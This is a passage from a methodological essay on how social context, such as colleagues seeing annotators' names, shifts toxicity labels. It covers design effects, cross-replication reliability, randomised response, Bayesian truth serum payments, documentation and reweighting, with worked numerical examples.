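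Labels from one person aren't independent, though. A strict annotator is strict on post after post, so the fiftieth label adds less information than the first. If each annotator gives $m$ labels, and any two labels from the same annotator have a correlation of $\rho$, the researcher needs $1 + (m-1)\rho$ times as many labels as if they were all independent. This factor is called the design effect. With 50 labels per annotator and a correlation of 0.1, it is 1 + 49 × 0.1 = 5.9.

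| Labels per annotator | Design effect | Labels needed per group | Annotators needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 353 | 353 |
| 10 | 1.9 | about 670 | 68 |
| 50 | 5.9 | about 2,080 | 42 |
| 200 | 20.9 | about 7,380 | 37 |
| 1,000 | 100.9 | about 35,600 | 36 |

Collecting more than about 50 labels from each annotator hardly helps. The test needs at least 36 annotators per group, no matter how many posts each one labels. The correlation of 0.1 is an assumption, and a small pilot would give a better estimate.

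By this standard, comparing the two invented teams of five could reliably show only a large difference. Each team's 5,000 labels carry about as much information as 50 independent ones, so a rise from 30% in one team would have to reach about 57% in the other to be detected reliably.

Annotators who share an office or a file also influence each other, so the researcher should assign whole teams to contexts and include several teams in each. With only one team per context, the researcher could not separate the effect of the names from the effect of one persuasive colleague. If the labels of two teammates correlate at just 0.02, the design effect for teams of five rises from 5.9 to 9.9, and each context then needs 14 teams, or 70 annotators.

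Accounting for clustering can change how strong a published result looks. Kern and colleagues report that their tests allowed for it. Annotators called 29.6% of tweets hateful with one screen design and 28.2% with another, and the paper gives a test statistic of 5.93 for that difference. Treating every label as independent would give only about 2.1, and a correlation of 0.1 within clusters would lower that to 0.9, below the usual threshold of about 2. Both groups labelled the same tweets, which can make the comparison more precise, but hardly enough to explain 5.93. With the same correlation, the largest gap in hate speech labels, 33.5% against 26.8%, would still be clear, with a statistic of about 4.1.

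### How much labels change when the context does not

People often give a different label when they see the same text again. In *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability* by Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran (2023), crowd workers who spoke German and English labelled 96 texts as hateful or not, then labelled them again two to eight weeks later. The 22 who passed every attention check gave the same label 74.5% of the time, with individual rates ranging from 20.0% to 91.6%. Some texts were in the other language the second time, but that didn't make people less consistent.

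A newer experiment on four labelling tasks found almost the same figure. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency is Key*, had 16 crowd workers label 50 texts per task twice, two weeks apart. The workers repeated their label 74.2% of the time overall and 74.4% of the time for offensive language. The researchers chose texts on which earlier annotators had disagreed, so the figure for ordinary texts is probably higher. Few projects could supply their own figure, since only 56 of more than 80,000 papers in the main archive of language-processing research reported how consistently annotators repeated their labels.

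An annotator who had a settled view of every text but gave the opposite label at random 15% of the time would be this consistent, since the probability of giving the same label twice would be 0.85² + 0.15² = 0.745. Random switching also makes any context effect look smaller. If names changed the label that 10% of annotators meant to give, all in the same direction, the reported share would move by only 7 percentage points.

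These figures matter most to a researcher who wants to save money by having the same people label posts anonymously and then under their names. If 26% of the labels change, about as many would have changed had both rounds been anonymous. The direction of the changes is more informative. If 15% of the labels go from "not toxic" to "toxic" and 11% go the other way, the share of posts labeled toxic rises by 4 percentage points. A comparison group that labels twice under unchanged conditions shows how much of that rise is due to practice or the passage of time.

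Majority labels are more stable than individual annotators' labels, but they also change. In the hate speech experiment, the majority answer of the 22 annotators was the same in both rounds for 88.4% of texts, so about one reference label in nine changed even though the annotators and their situation had not. With five annotators per text, more would probably have changed.

Agreement between annotators also varies from one collection to the next. Qarout, Checco and colleagues (2019), in *Platform-Related Factors in Repeatability and Reproducibility of Crowdsourcing Tasks*, repeated two text-labelling tasks five times on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a week apart, with new workers each time. Inel, Draws and Aroyo (2023), in *Collect, Measure, Repeat*, calculated Krippendorff's alpha for each round. It ranged from 0.59 to 0.72 for tweets about disasters and from 0.20 to 0.41 for product reviews.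 The gap between the highest and lowest weeks for product reviews is about twice the drop from 0.29 to 0.19 between the two invented teams, even though the task was the same each week.

An expert can be even less consistent. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), one expert divided Sumerian myths into episodes and labeled each with one of seven narrative functions, then repeated the work five weeks to ten months later. The expert had written the scheme, but agreement between their own labels, corrected for chance, was only 0.17 to 0.29. A result from one reader of ancient myths tells us little about toxicity labels, but it is a reason to measure the baseline for each task instead of using one from another task.

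### Comparing two datasets that already exist

When two groups have already labelled the same texts, cross-replication reliability measures how well annotators in one group agree with annotators in the other. Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo (2021), in *Cross-replication Reliability*, define it as

$$\kappa_x = 1 - \frac{d_o}{d_e}.$$

To calculate $d_o$, take one label from each dataset for the same text and note whether they differ. The share of all such pairs that differ is $d_o$. For $d_e$, do the same with every pair of labels from the two datasets, whichever texts they belong to, which gives the disagreement to expect by chance. With $n$ texts, $R$ labels per text in dataset $X$ and $S$ in dataset $Y$,

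$$d_o = \frac{1}{nRS}\sum_{i}\sum_{r}\sum_{s} D(x_{ri}, y_{si}), \qquad d_e = \frac{1}{n^2RS}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\sum_{r}\sum_{s} D(x_{ri}, y_{sj}),$$

where $D$ is 0 if the two labels match and 1 if they don't. The result is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for no more than chance.

Annotators who disagree within their own group will also disagree with the other group, so a low $\kappa_x$ doesn't prove that the groups differ. Wong and colleagues therefore divide it by the agreement inside each dataset:

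$$\text{normalised } \kappa_x = \frac{\kappa_x}{\sqrt{\text{IRR}_X}\,\sqrt{\text{IRR}_Y}},$$

where IRR, or inter-rater reliability, is the agreement within one dataset on the same kind of scale. A value near 1 means that annotators agree across the groups about as well as they do within them.

Wong and colleagues tried this on four million judgements of facial expressions in videos. They collected the judgements with the same template in Mexico City, Kuala Lumpur and Budapest.

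| Emotion and cities | Agreement within each city | $\kappa_x$ | Normalised $\kappa_x$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadness, Mexico City and Budapest | 0.51 and 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| Awe, Mexico City and Budapest | 0.12 and 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.69 |
| Contentment, Mexico City and Kuala Lumpur | 0.45 and 0.64 | −0.03 | −0.06 |

Annotators within Mexico City and within Kuala Lumpur agreed moderately well about which faces showed contentment, but the two cities chose different faces. The agreement score within either city would not have shown this difference. For awe, agreement between the cities was low mostly because agreement within each city was low. These are judgements of faces by people in different places, so they demonstrate the method but are not direct evidence about audiences or text.

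The normalised score can miss an effect of social context that raises every item's average score together. Wong and colleagues found that the normalised score closely tracks the correlation between the two datasets' average scores for each item, and such a shift hardly changes a correlation. In the invented example whose two teams ranked the models in opposite orders, 59% of the named team's labels were "toxic", compared with 49% of the anonymous team's, and a fifth of the reference labels changed. Yet $\kappa_x$ is 0.23 and the normalised score is 0.98, which looks like an almost perfect replication.

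This happens because the difference between the overall rates enters the calculation only as a square. With two labels and toxic shares of $P$ and $Q$, the expected disagreement is

$$d_e = P(1-P) + Q(1-Q) + (P-Q)^2.$$

Here the last term contributes 0.01 to a total of 0.50. Both teams still rank the posts in the same order from least to most toxic, and the score mainly measures that order.

Uneven pressure is easier to detect. Suppose 20 of the posts that 20% of annotators privately find toxic are jokes about immigrants, and half of the named annotators who find such a joke harmless call it toxic anyway. The share of named annotators who label each joke toxic rises to 60%, and no other post is affected. The overall rate rises by only 8 percentage points, less than before, but the normalised score falls to 0.79 because the jokes now rank above posts that used to rank above them. Researchers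 should therefore report the two overall rates next to the normalised score. Wong and colleagues leave confidence intervals for the score to further work and suggest resampling the data for a rough estimate.

### Why a gap between datasets is not an effect of context

Suppose an old dataset from named employees has 40% toxic labels and a new one from anonymous crowd workers has 30% for the same posts. The gap combines the effects of a different audience, different annotators, a different year and usually a different platform. Comparing the two percentages can't separate these effects, and larger datasets would only measure their sum more precisely.

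Each of the other causes can have a large effect. Qarout and colleagues found that data quality stayed stable when they repeated a task on the same platform, but differed significantly between platforms. Labelling can also change over time even if the annotators stay the same. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026), three native Setswana speakers labelled 3,565 tweets in eight batches, and their agreement fell by more than 32 points on a 100-point scale over the project. Two of the three seemed to start labelling without paying much attention.

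In the same project, agreement was 0.98 on tweets that the annotators labelled within a minute of each other and 0.65 on tweets they labelled more than a day apart. What looks like an effect of timing can have a social cause. Three people who work at the same moment may be equally fresh, or they may be sitting together and comparing answers. Timestamps can't distinguish between these explanations, but a researcher can use them to decide which labels to ask about.

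The German–English experiment contains a gap between datasets. Two annotators had originally labelled its texts and reported almost perfect agreement. The majority of the 22 new annotators matched the original label on only 74% of the English versions. The original pair may have influenced each other or shared an unusual view of hate speech, or the new annotators may have read the brief instructions differently, and the labels are consistent with all of these explanations.

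Statistical adjustment can account only for recorded causes. A researcher who knows the annotators' ages and countries can compare similar people across the two datasets, but can't adjust for an audience that neither dataset's description mentions. *On the State of Reporting in Crowdsourcing Experiments* (2021) warns that leaving out details of how researchers ran a crowd task can prevent a fair comparison.

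Having some of the texts labeled again is more informative. The researcher can draw a few hundred at random, recruit new annotators from one pool and randomly assign them to imitations of the two original contexts. If the named group again labels about 10 percentage points more posts toxic, the audience becomes a plausible explanation for the old gap. If the groups match, and the test was large enough to detect such a gap, the researcher should look first at who the original annotators were and when they worked. But an imitation can't recreate months in a shared office, so a null result is weaker evidence against a social effect when the original team had worked together for a long time.

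## Collecting labels under conditions that suit their use

Removing an annotator's audience can make labels better for one purpose and worse for another. A requester therefore has to decide what the labels should represent before choosing how to collect them.

### Private reactions or labels that others can check

One view is that labels should record private judgements. Someone who comes across a joke about immigrants while scrolling has no colleagues watching and no rules to apply. A developer who wants to predict how many readers the joke will offend needs annotators to label it under similar conditions. If annotators have edited their labels to suit colleagues, the developer learns what was acceptable in the annotators' office rather than how readers will react.

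The other view is that annotators should give labels they could defend to other people. A platform that removes a post usually does so under a published rule, and the post's writer may ask for an explanation. If the only explanation is that five people privately disliked the post, the writer has nothing to check or contest. Having to explain a label might also discourage annotators from acting on prejudice. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) cites evidence that non-Black annotators are more likely to rate African American English as toxic. A platform wouldn't want its filter to learn that tendency, though a researcher studying readers' reactions would want to record it.

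Röttger and colleagues draw a related distinction between descriptive instructions, under which annotators give their own views, and prescriptive instructions, under which annotators apply a view the requester has written down. They randomly assigned 60 annotators to three groups of 20, and each group labelled the same 200 tweets.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
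| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?", with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| The same question, with only a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

The annotators who got only a short definition disagreed with each other about as much as those who gave their personal view, and largely on the same posts. A requester who wants annotators to apply a rule therefore has to explain it in detail. The guidelines that Facebook's moderators used in 2021, for example, were 300 pages long.

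Instructions don't determine who the audience should be, however. An annotator can apply a written rule in private, and a frightened annotator can misapply it. If the rule covers only threats and the named team in the invented example flags a mild joke to avoid an argument, the label reflects neither a private reaction nor the rule. A better audience for rule-based labels is a reviewer who asks for reasons, judges them by the written rule and doesn't reveal their own opinion of the post. Lerner and Tetlock found that accountability makes people think harder under conditions close to these.

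| Use of the dataset | Labels to collect | What to release |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting how many readers a post will offend | private judgements of people like those readers | the share who gave each label |
| Training or testing a filter for a published policy | the policy's verdict, with a reason | one label and the reason |
| Learning which chatbot responses users like | private preferences | the share who preferred each response |
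| Checking whether a policy matches readers' views | both kinds, for the same posts | both, kept separate |

*On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2023) similarly recommends prescriptive guidelines for content moderation and a looser definition of hate for descriptive work. Denton and colleagues advise requesters to base the choice on the dataset's purpose rather than convenience. Convenience still matters because private reactions are expensive to measure well. Röttger and colleagues mention a study that collected toxicity labels from 641 people, but for only 15 posts. A requester who can afford only five annotators per post can estimate how readers divide over a whole collection, but not over any one post.

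### Aliases that last for the whole project

A stable alias is an invented name that an annotator keeps throughout a project. One person, such as a payroll administrator, holds the list that links aliases to people. Reviewers see the alias and its record of past work, while colleagues see the alias or nothing. This is meant to keep annotators from worrying about colleagues' opinions while still giving them a reason to be careful. Birdwatch's aliases worked this way, and its fact-checks improved, though not necessarily because of the aliases.

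In a small team, the protection is weak because one alias links all of a person's labels. Suppose a colleague in a team of five remembers from conversation how you labelled five posts. The colleague can rule out their own alias, which leaves yours and three others. If any two annotators give a post the same label 60% of the time, and their matches are independent, the chance that only your alias matches all five labels is (1 − 0.6⁵)³, or about 78%. The colleague would then know how you labelled the other 995 posts. Showing colleagues a new alias for each batch would limit how many labels they could link to you, and the administrator could still combine the batches into one record for quality checks.

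An alias doesn't protect annotators from rejection, and the record attached to it can put pressure on them. In *The Problems with Proxies*, Rothschild, Wang and colleagues (2024) interviewed 52 requesters on crowdsourcing platforms. They link requesters' reliance on numbers to the near-anonymity of the work, whereas employees get fuller performance reviews. If aliases are scored on agreement with other annotators, someone with an unusual view still has a reason to hide it. Scoring aliases only on posts with an obvious answer avoids most of this problem.

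### A first label before any discussion

Teams can discuss their labels and still preserve independent first judgements if each annotator first labels the post alone and the software locks the answer. After the team discusses the post, each annotator gives a second label, and the requester keeps both. The first labels suit a study of readers' reactions, while the second labels, with the reasons people gave, suit a filter that has to follow a policy. In Deutsch and Gerard's line experiment, writing an answer down first reduced conformity far more than anonymity did.

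The team should finish all the first labels before any discussion, so that discussing some posts can't influence the labels on others. Annotators then can't clear up a confusing definition as they work, so the team should do that beforehand on practice posts that won't enter the dataset. Annotators may also adjust their first labels if they expect colleagues to see who gave each one. To prevent this, the discussion leader can show only the split, such as three to two, and ask for the best argument for each label.

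Discussion also takes a lot of paid time. If five annotators discuss each of 1,000 posts for two minutes, they spend about 167 person-hours. Limiting discussion to the 200 most divided posts cuts this to about 33, but the team will then miss posts that everyone misread in the same way. Also discussing a small random sample of unanimous posts would show how common such shared misreadings are.

### Randomised response

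Anyone who reads a file of ordinary labels knows what each annotator reported. *Randomized Response* (Warner, 1965) proposed a survey method that makes every answer ambiguous. Interviewees used a spinner that the interviewer couldn't see, but two coins would work for labelling. Before judging a post, the annotator tosses both coins in private. If both land heads, which happens a quarter of the time, the annotator answers "Is this post harmless?" Otherwise, the annotator answers "Is this post toxic?" The annotator submits only "yes" or "no".

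Let $\pi$ be the share of annotators who privately find the post toxic and $p$ the chance of getting the direct question. The expected share of "yes" answers is

$$\lambda = p\pi + (1-p)(1-\pi), \quad \text{so} \quad \pi = \frac{\lambda - (1-p)}{2p-1}.$$

With $p$ = 0.75, if 45% of answers are "yes", the estimated share who find the post toxic is (0.45 − 0.25) / 0.5 = 40%.

A colleague who sees a single randomised "yes" learns fairly little. If 40% of annotators find the post toxic, the "yes" raises the chance that this annotator does to 67%, whereas an honest direct "yes" would have raised it to 100%. The protection weakens as the annotator gives more answers. In the earlier example of ten similar jokes, ten direct "not toxic" labels raised a colleague's estimate that the annotator was hostile to immigrants from 20% to about 96%. Ten randomised "no" answers would still raise it to about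 78%. An annotator with a thousand posts to label would need more randomness per post, which makes the estimated share of annotators who find a post toxic less precise.

Even with these two coins, much of the precision goes. The standard error of the estimate is

$$\frac{1}{2p-1}\sqrt{\frac{\lambda(1-\lambda)}{n}},$$

which is about 10 percentage points with 100 annotators, compared with 5 for honest direct answers. In Warner's own example, 400 randomised answers were only as precise as 100 honest direct ones. With five annotators per post, the standard error is 44 points. If one of the five says "yes", the formula estimates that −10% of annotators find the post toxic. Pooled over 1,000 posts, though, the same 5,000 answers would give the overall toxic share to within about 1.4 points if they were independent.

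The method can therefore estimate a label distribution for a large panel or a whole collection, but it doesn't give a reliable label for a single post. By design, each answer has a one-in-four chance of being the opposite of what the annotator thinks. Suppose five annotators judge a weather report that all of them find harmless. About 10% of the time, at least three will still answer "yes", giving the report a "toxic" majority.

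Randomised response is worth this loss only if direct answers are biased enough. Warner compared the two methods by mean squared error, which combines bias with random variation, for 1,000 people of whom 60% belong to a sensitive group. If a tenth of that group deny it when asked directly, randomising with $p$ = 0.7 cuts the mean squared error to 40% of that from direct questions. If instead 5% of people in the group and 5% of those outside it misreport, their errors almost cancel, and randomising makes the mean squared error 4.5 times as large.

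These figures assume that everyone cooperates fully with the randomised version, and Warner called randomisation's effect on cooperation an empirical question. Annotators also have to believe that nobody is recording the coin flips, which is easier with real coins than with an animation on the requester's website. The ambiguity protects careless annotators too, because a reviewer can't tell a random click from an honest answer to the opposite question.

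### Paying for honest answers without knowing the truth

Paying annotators to agree penalises honest minority views and can discourage expertise. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, describes someone who recognises an Iberian lynx in a picture but earns more by typing "lynx", because few others will know the species. Lehmann also reviews more than 25 payment schemes that economists have designed to reward honesty when nobody can check the answer.

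Prelec proposed the best known, the Bayesian truth serum, in 2004. Annotators give a label and predict what share of the others will give each label. The scheme then pays more for labels that turn out to be more common than people predicted. An annotator who chooses label $k$ scores

$$\ln\frac{\bar{x}_k}{\bar{y}_k} + \alpha\sum_j \bar{x}_j \ln\frac{y_j}{\bar{x}_j}.$$

Here $\bar{x}_k$ is the share of annotators who chose $k$, and $\bar{y}_k$ is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share. The second part is higher when the annotator's own predictions, $y_j$, are closer to the actual shares, and $\alpha$ sets its weight. If 40% of annotators call a post toxic and the average prediction was 30%, an annotator who chose "toxic" scores ln(0.4/0.3) = 0.29 before the second part is added, while one who chose "not toxic" scores about −0.15, even though that is the majority label.

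This scheme rewards honest labels because people tend to treat their own reaction as evidence of how others react. Suppose annotators believe that half of all posts like this one seem toxic to 60% of people, and the other half to only 20%. An annotator who finds the post toxic will suspect that it is in the first group, and will expect 50% of the others to agree. An annotator who finds it harmless will expect 33% to call it toxic. People who find the post toxic therefore expect that label to be more common than annotators predict on average.

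Peer prediction uses the same idea with one question instead of two. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026), which applies it to language models, explains that honest and informative answers better predict other people's answers. In the example, the requester converts a report of "toxic" into a 50% forecast that another annotator will say "toxic", and a report of "not toxic" into a 33% forecast. The annotator's score is the logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to the other annotator's actual label. The table shows each annotator's expected score if everyone else is honest. It leaves out the part of the truth serum that scores predictions.

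| Private view and scheme | Expected score for reporting "toxic" | Expected score for reporting "not toxic" |
|---|---|---|
| Finds the post toxic, truth serum | 0.11 | −0.19 |
| Finds the post harmless, truth serum | −0.28 | 0.05 |
| Finds the post toxic, peer prediction | −0.69 | −0.75 |
| Finds the post harmless, peer prediction | −0.69 | −0.64 |

Annotators earn more by answering honestly in every row, and a flat fee could make all the payments positive. But the result depends on the strong assumption that annotators share the same starting beliefs about how posts divide people, and for peer prediction the requester must also know those beliefs. Lehmann points to public datasets in which people's starting beliefs differ widely.

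The basic truth serum also needs a large group. With five annotators, each person's own label adds 20 percentage points to the share that determines their score. If one person predicts that nobody will choose a label, the geometric mean of the predictions for that label is zero, and the score for choosing it is infinite. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026), which uses the truth serum to train language models, scores 64 answers at a time and keeps predictions away from 0% and 100%. It notes that Prelec also published a formula that leaves out the answers of the two people being compared and works for groups as small as three.

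Annotators who coordinate can defeat both schemes. If everyone says "not toxic" to every post under peer prediction, each scores −0.41, which is better than either honest score. Gao and colleagues (2014) tested a simple version of peer prediction on Mechanical Turk, and Lehmann reports that workers soon coordinated on false answers that paid more. Workers paid a flat fee were more truthful. The workers played many rounds of a simple game in which honesty took no effort, so the result may overstate the danger for ordinary labelling. Still, a requester can't assume that paying for honesty is better than paying a fair fixed rate.

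In most experiments on the truth serum, researchers told people that honest answers would earn more but didn't explain the formula, which Lehmann calls the intimidation method. In *Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments*, Frank, Cebrian and colleagues asked people to toss a coin five times and paid them a cent for every head they reported. Honest reports were expected to be 50% tails. Tails made up 43% of reports in the control group and 47% among people who were told that an algorithm would score their truthfulness. In a similar experiment with dice, also showing people their scores didn't improve results significantly more than the announcement alone.

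Two other experiments that Lehmann reviews come closer to testing social desirability bias. Weaver and Prelec found that people who gave real money donated 44% of their earnings, while people who were only asked what they would give said 77%. The announcement lowered that figure to 47%. In Barrage and Lee's experiment, 40% of students voted for a real donation and 81% for a hypothetical one, and the announcement lowered the hypothetical vote only to 66%. The announcement may also mislead people, because honesty maximises their pay only if the scheme's assumptions hold.

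Evidence from crowd tasks is more limited. Lehmann reports that Shaw and colleagues (2011) found that laypeople judged the quality of content more accurately with the announcement than with another scoring rule. *Incentives to Counter Bias in Human Computation* reports that a related bonus on Mechanical Turk corrected biases that adding workers could not, and raised accuracy by up to 80%. Measuring accuracy requires a known answer, so neither result shows that such payments would reveal what annotators privately think of a divisive joke. Asking annotators to predict the majority's answer might also make them think about the majority more, as Hube and colleagues' experiment on opinionated statements suggests. Payment also leaves the label visible, so a bonus of a few cents may not outweigh an annotator's concern about what colleagues might say.

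Lehmann concludes that the evidence doesn't yet justify using these schemes in practice. For most labelling projects, a flat fee and a promise not to reject honest minority labels would be simpler, and annotators would at least understand them.

### What a dataset's description should add

These choices help later users of a dataset only if somebody writes them down. CrowdWorkSheets, the documentation framework by Díaz and colleagues, has 25 questions for requesters about the task, the annotators, the platform, the analysis and the release of the data. The questions cover the exact instructions, the risks to annotators, how the requester selected them, how much they earned, and how their individual answers relate to the final labels.

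The framework covers social context only in part:

- *Who can identify the annotator?* No question asks this, although the accompanying advice warns requesters not to make annotators identifiable by publishing their demographics.
- *Who sees the labels?* One question asks whether annotators knew how the data would be made public. None asks about colleagues or reviewers.
- *Whose answers does the annotator see?* No question covers this. One asks how communication with annotators affected their work, which might bring out a weekly meeting but probably not a shared file.
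- *What follows from a label?* The framework asks about pay and quality checks, but not about rejection. Díaz and colleagues discuss rejection elsewhere, and cite a survey in which 94% of crowdworkers had had work rejected or gone unpaid.

Their worked example shows why the omissions matter. The invented requester admits that some annotators will give whatever answers they think the requester wants, and assumes that "these responses are randomly distributed". But the annotators' guesses would probably lean the same way, because this requester has told them the purpose of the work and removed anyone who failed to flag certain tweets as toxic. The assumption would be safe if annotators had no idea what the requester wanted.

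A record of the missing facts can be very short. For the invented named team, it might read:

- Colleagues and the requester could link labels to names. The public could not.
- Colleagues could read every label at the end of each day. Nobody saw another label for a post before submitting their own.
- The requester rejected no labels and paid no bonus for agreement.
- Afterwards, four of the five annotators knew that colleagues could see their names.

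The last item has to come from the annotators. Rothschild and colleagues point out that workers are best placed to describe how a dataset was made, but that requesters are usually the ones asked to document it. A requester may not know that workers shared a guide to the "right" answers, or that three of them sat at the same table.

Survey firms already publish comparable details. Eckman and colleagues describe a transparency scheme in the United States whose members disclose question wording, recruitment and weighting. Their polls have been more accurate than those of other firms. This may be because careful firms are more willing to join, but a requester's willingness to answer four questions about social context could also indicate careful work.

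### Why reweighting leaves shared pressure in place

Researchers often correct an unbalanced group of annotators by weighting their labels. If older people are overrepresented, each older person's label counts for less, so each age group contributes in proportion to its share of the population. Eckman and colleagues recommend testing this for training data, but caution that weighting works only if the researcher has recorded the characteristics that affect both who takes the work and how they label.

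Even perfect demographic data can't remove a pressure that affects everyone. Suppose half of the population is younger and half older, and that 50% of younger people and 30% of older people privately find a post toxic. The true share is 40%. The annotators are 80% older, so their private judgements would average 34%, and weighting would correctly raise this to 40%. Now suppose that one in five of those who find the post harmless call it toxic because colleagues can see their names:

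| | Younger annotators | Older annotators | Unweighted average | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privately find the post toxic | 50% | 30% | 34% | 40% |
| Report it as toxic | 60% | 44% | 47.2% | 52% |

Weighting the reported labels moves the estimate further from the truth. The shortage of younger annotators had been offsetting part of the error caused by the pressure, and weighting corrects only the shortage. No set of positive weights would bring the estimate down to 40%, because both groups' reported shares are above it. If the pressure affected one group more than the other, weighting would change the size of the error without removing its cause.

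Undoing the shift requires the rates at which people misreport. With $a$ again the chance that someone who finds a post harmless reports it as toxic, and $b$ the chance of the reverse, a reported share $r$ corresponds to a private share of

$$\frac{r-a}{1-a-b}.$$

With $a$ = 0.2 and $b$ = 0, the weighted 52% becomes (0.52 − 0.2) / 0.8 = 40%. Warner's correction is the same formula with both rates set to 0.25. Coins determine those rates in randomised response, so the researcher knows them, but in an office somebody has to estimate them by having a random part of the team label the same posts anonymously.
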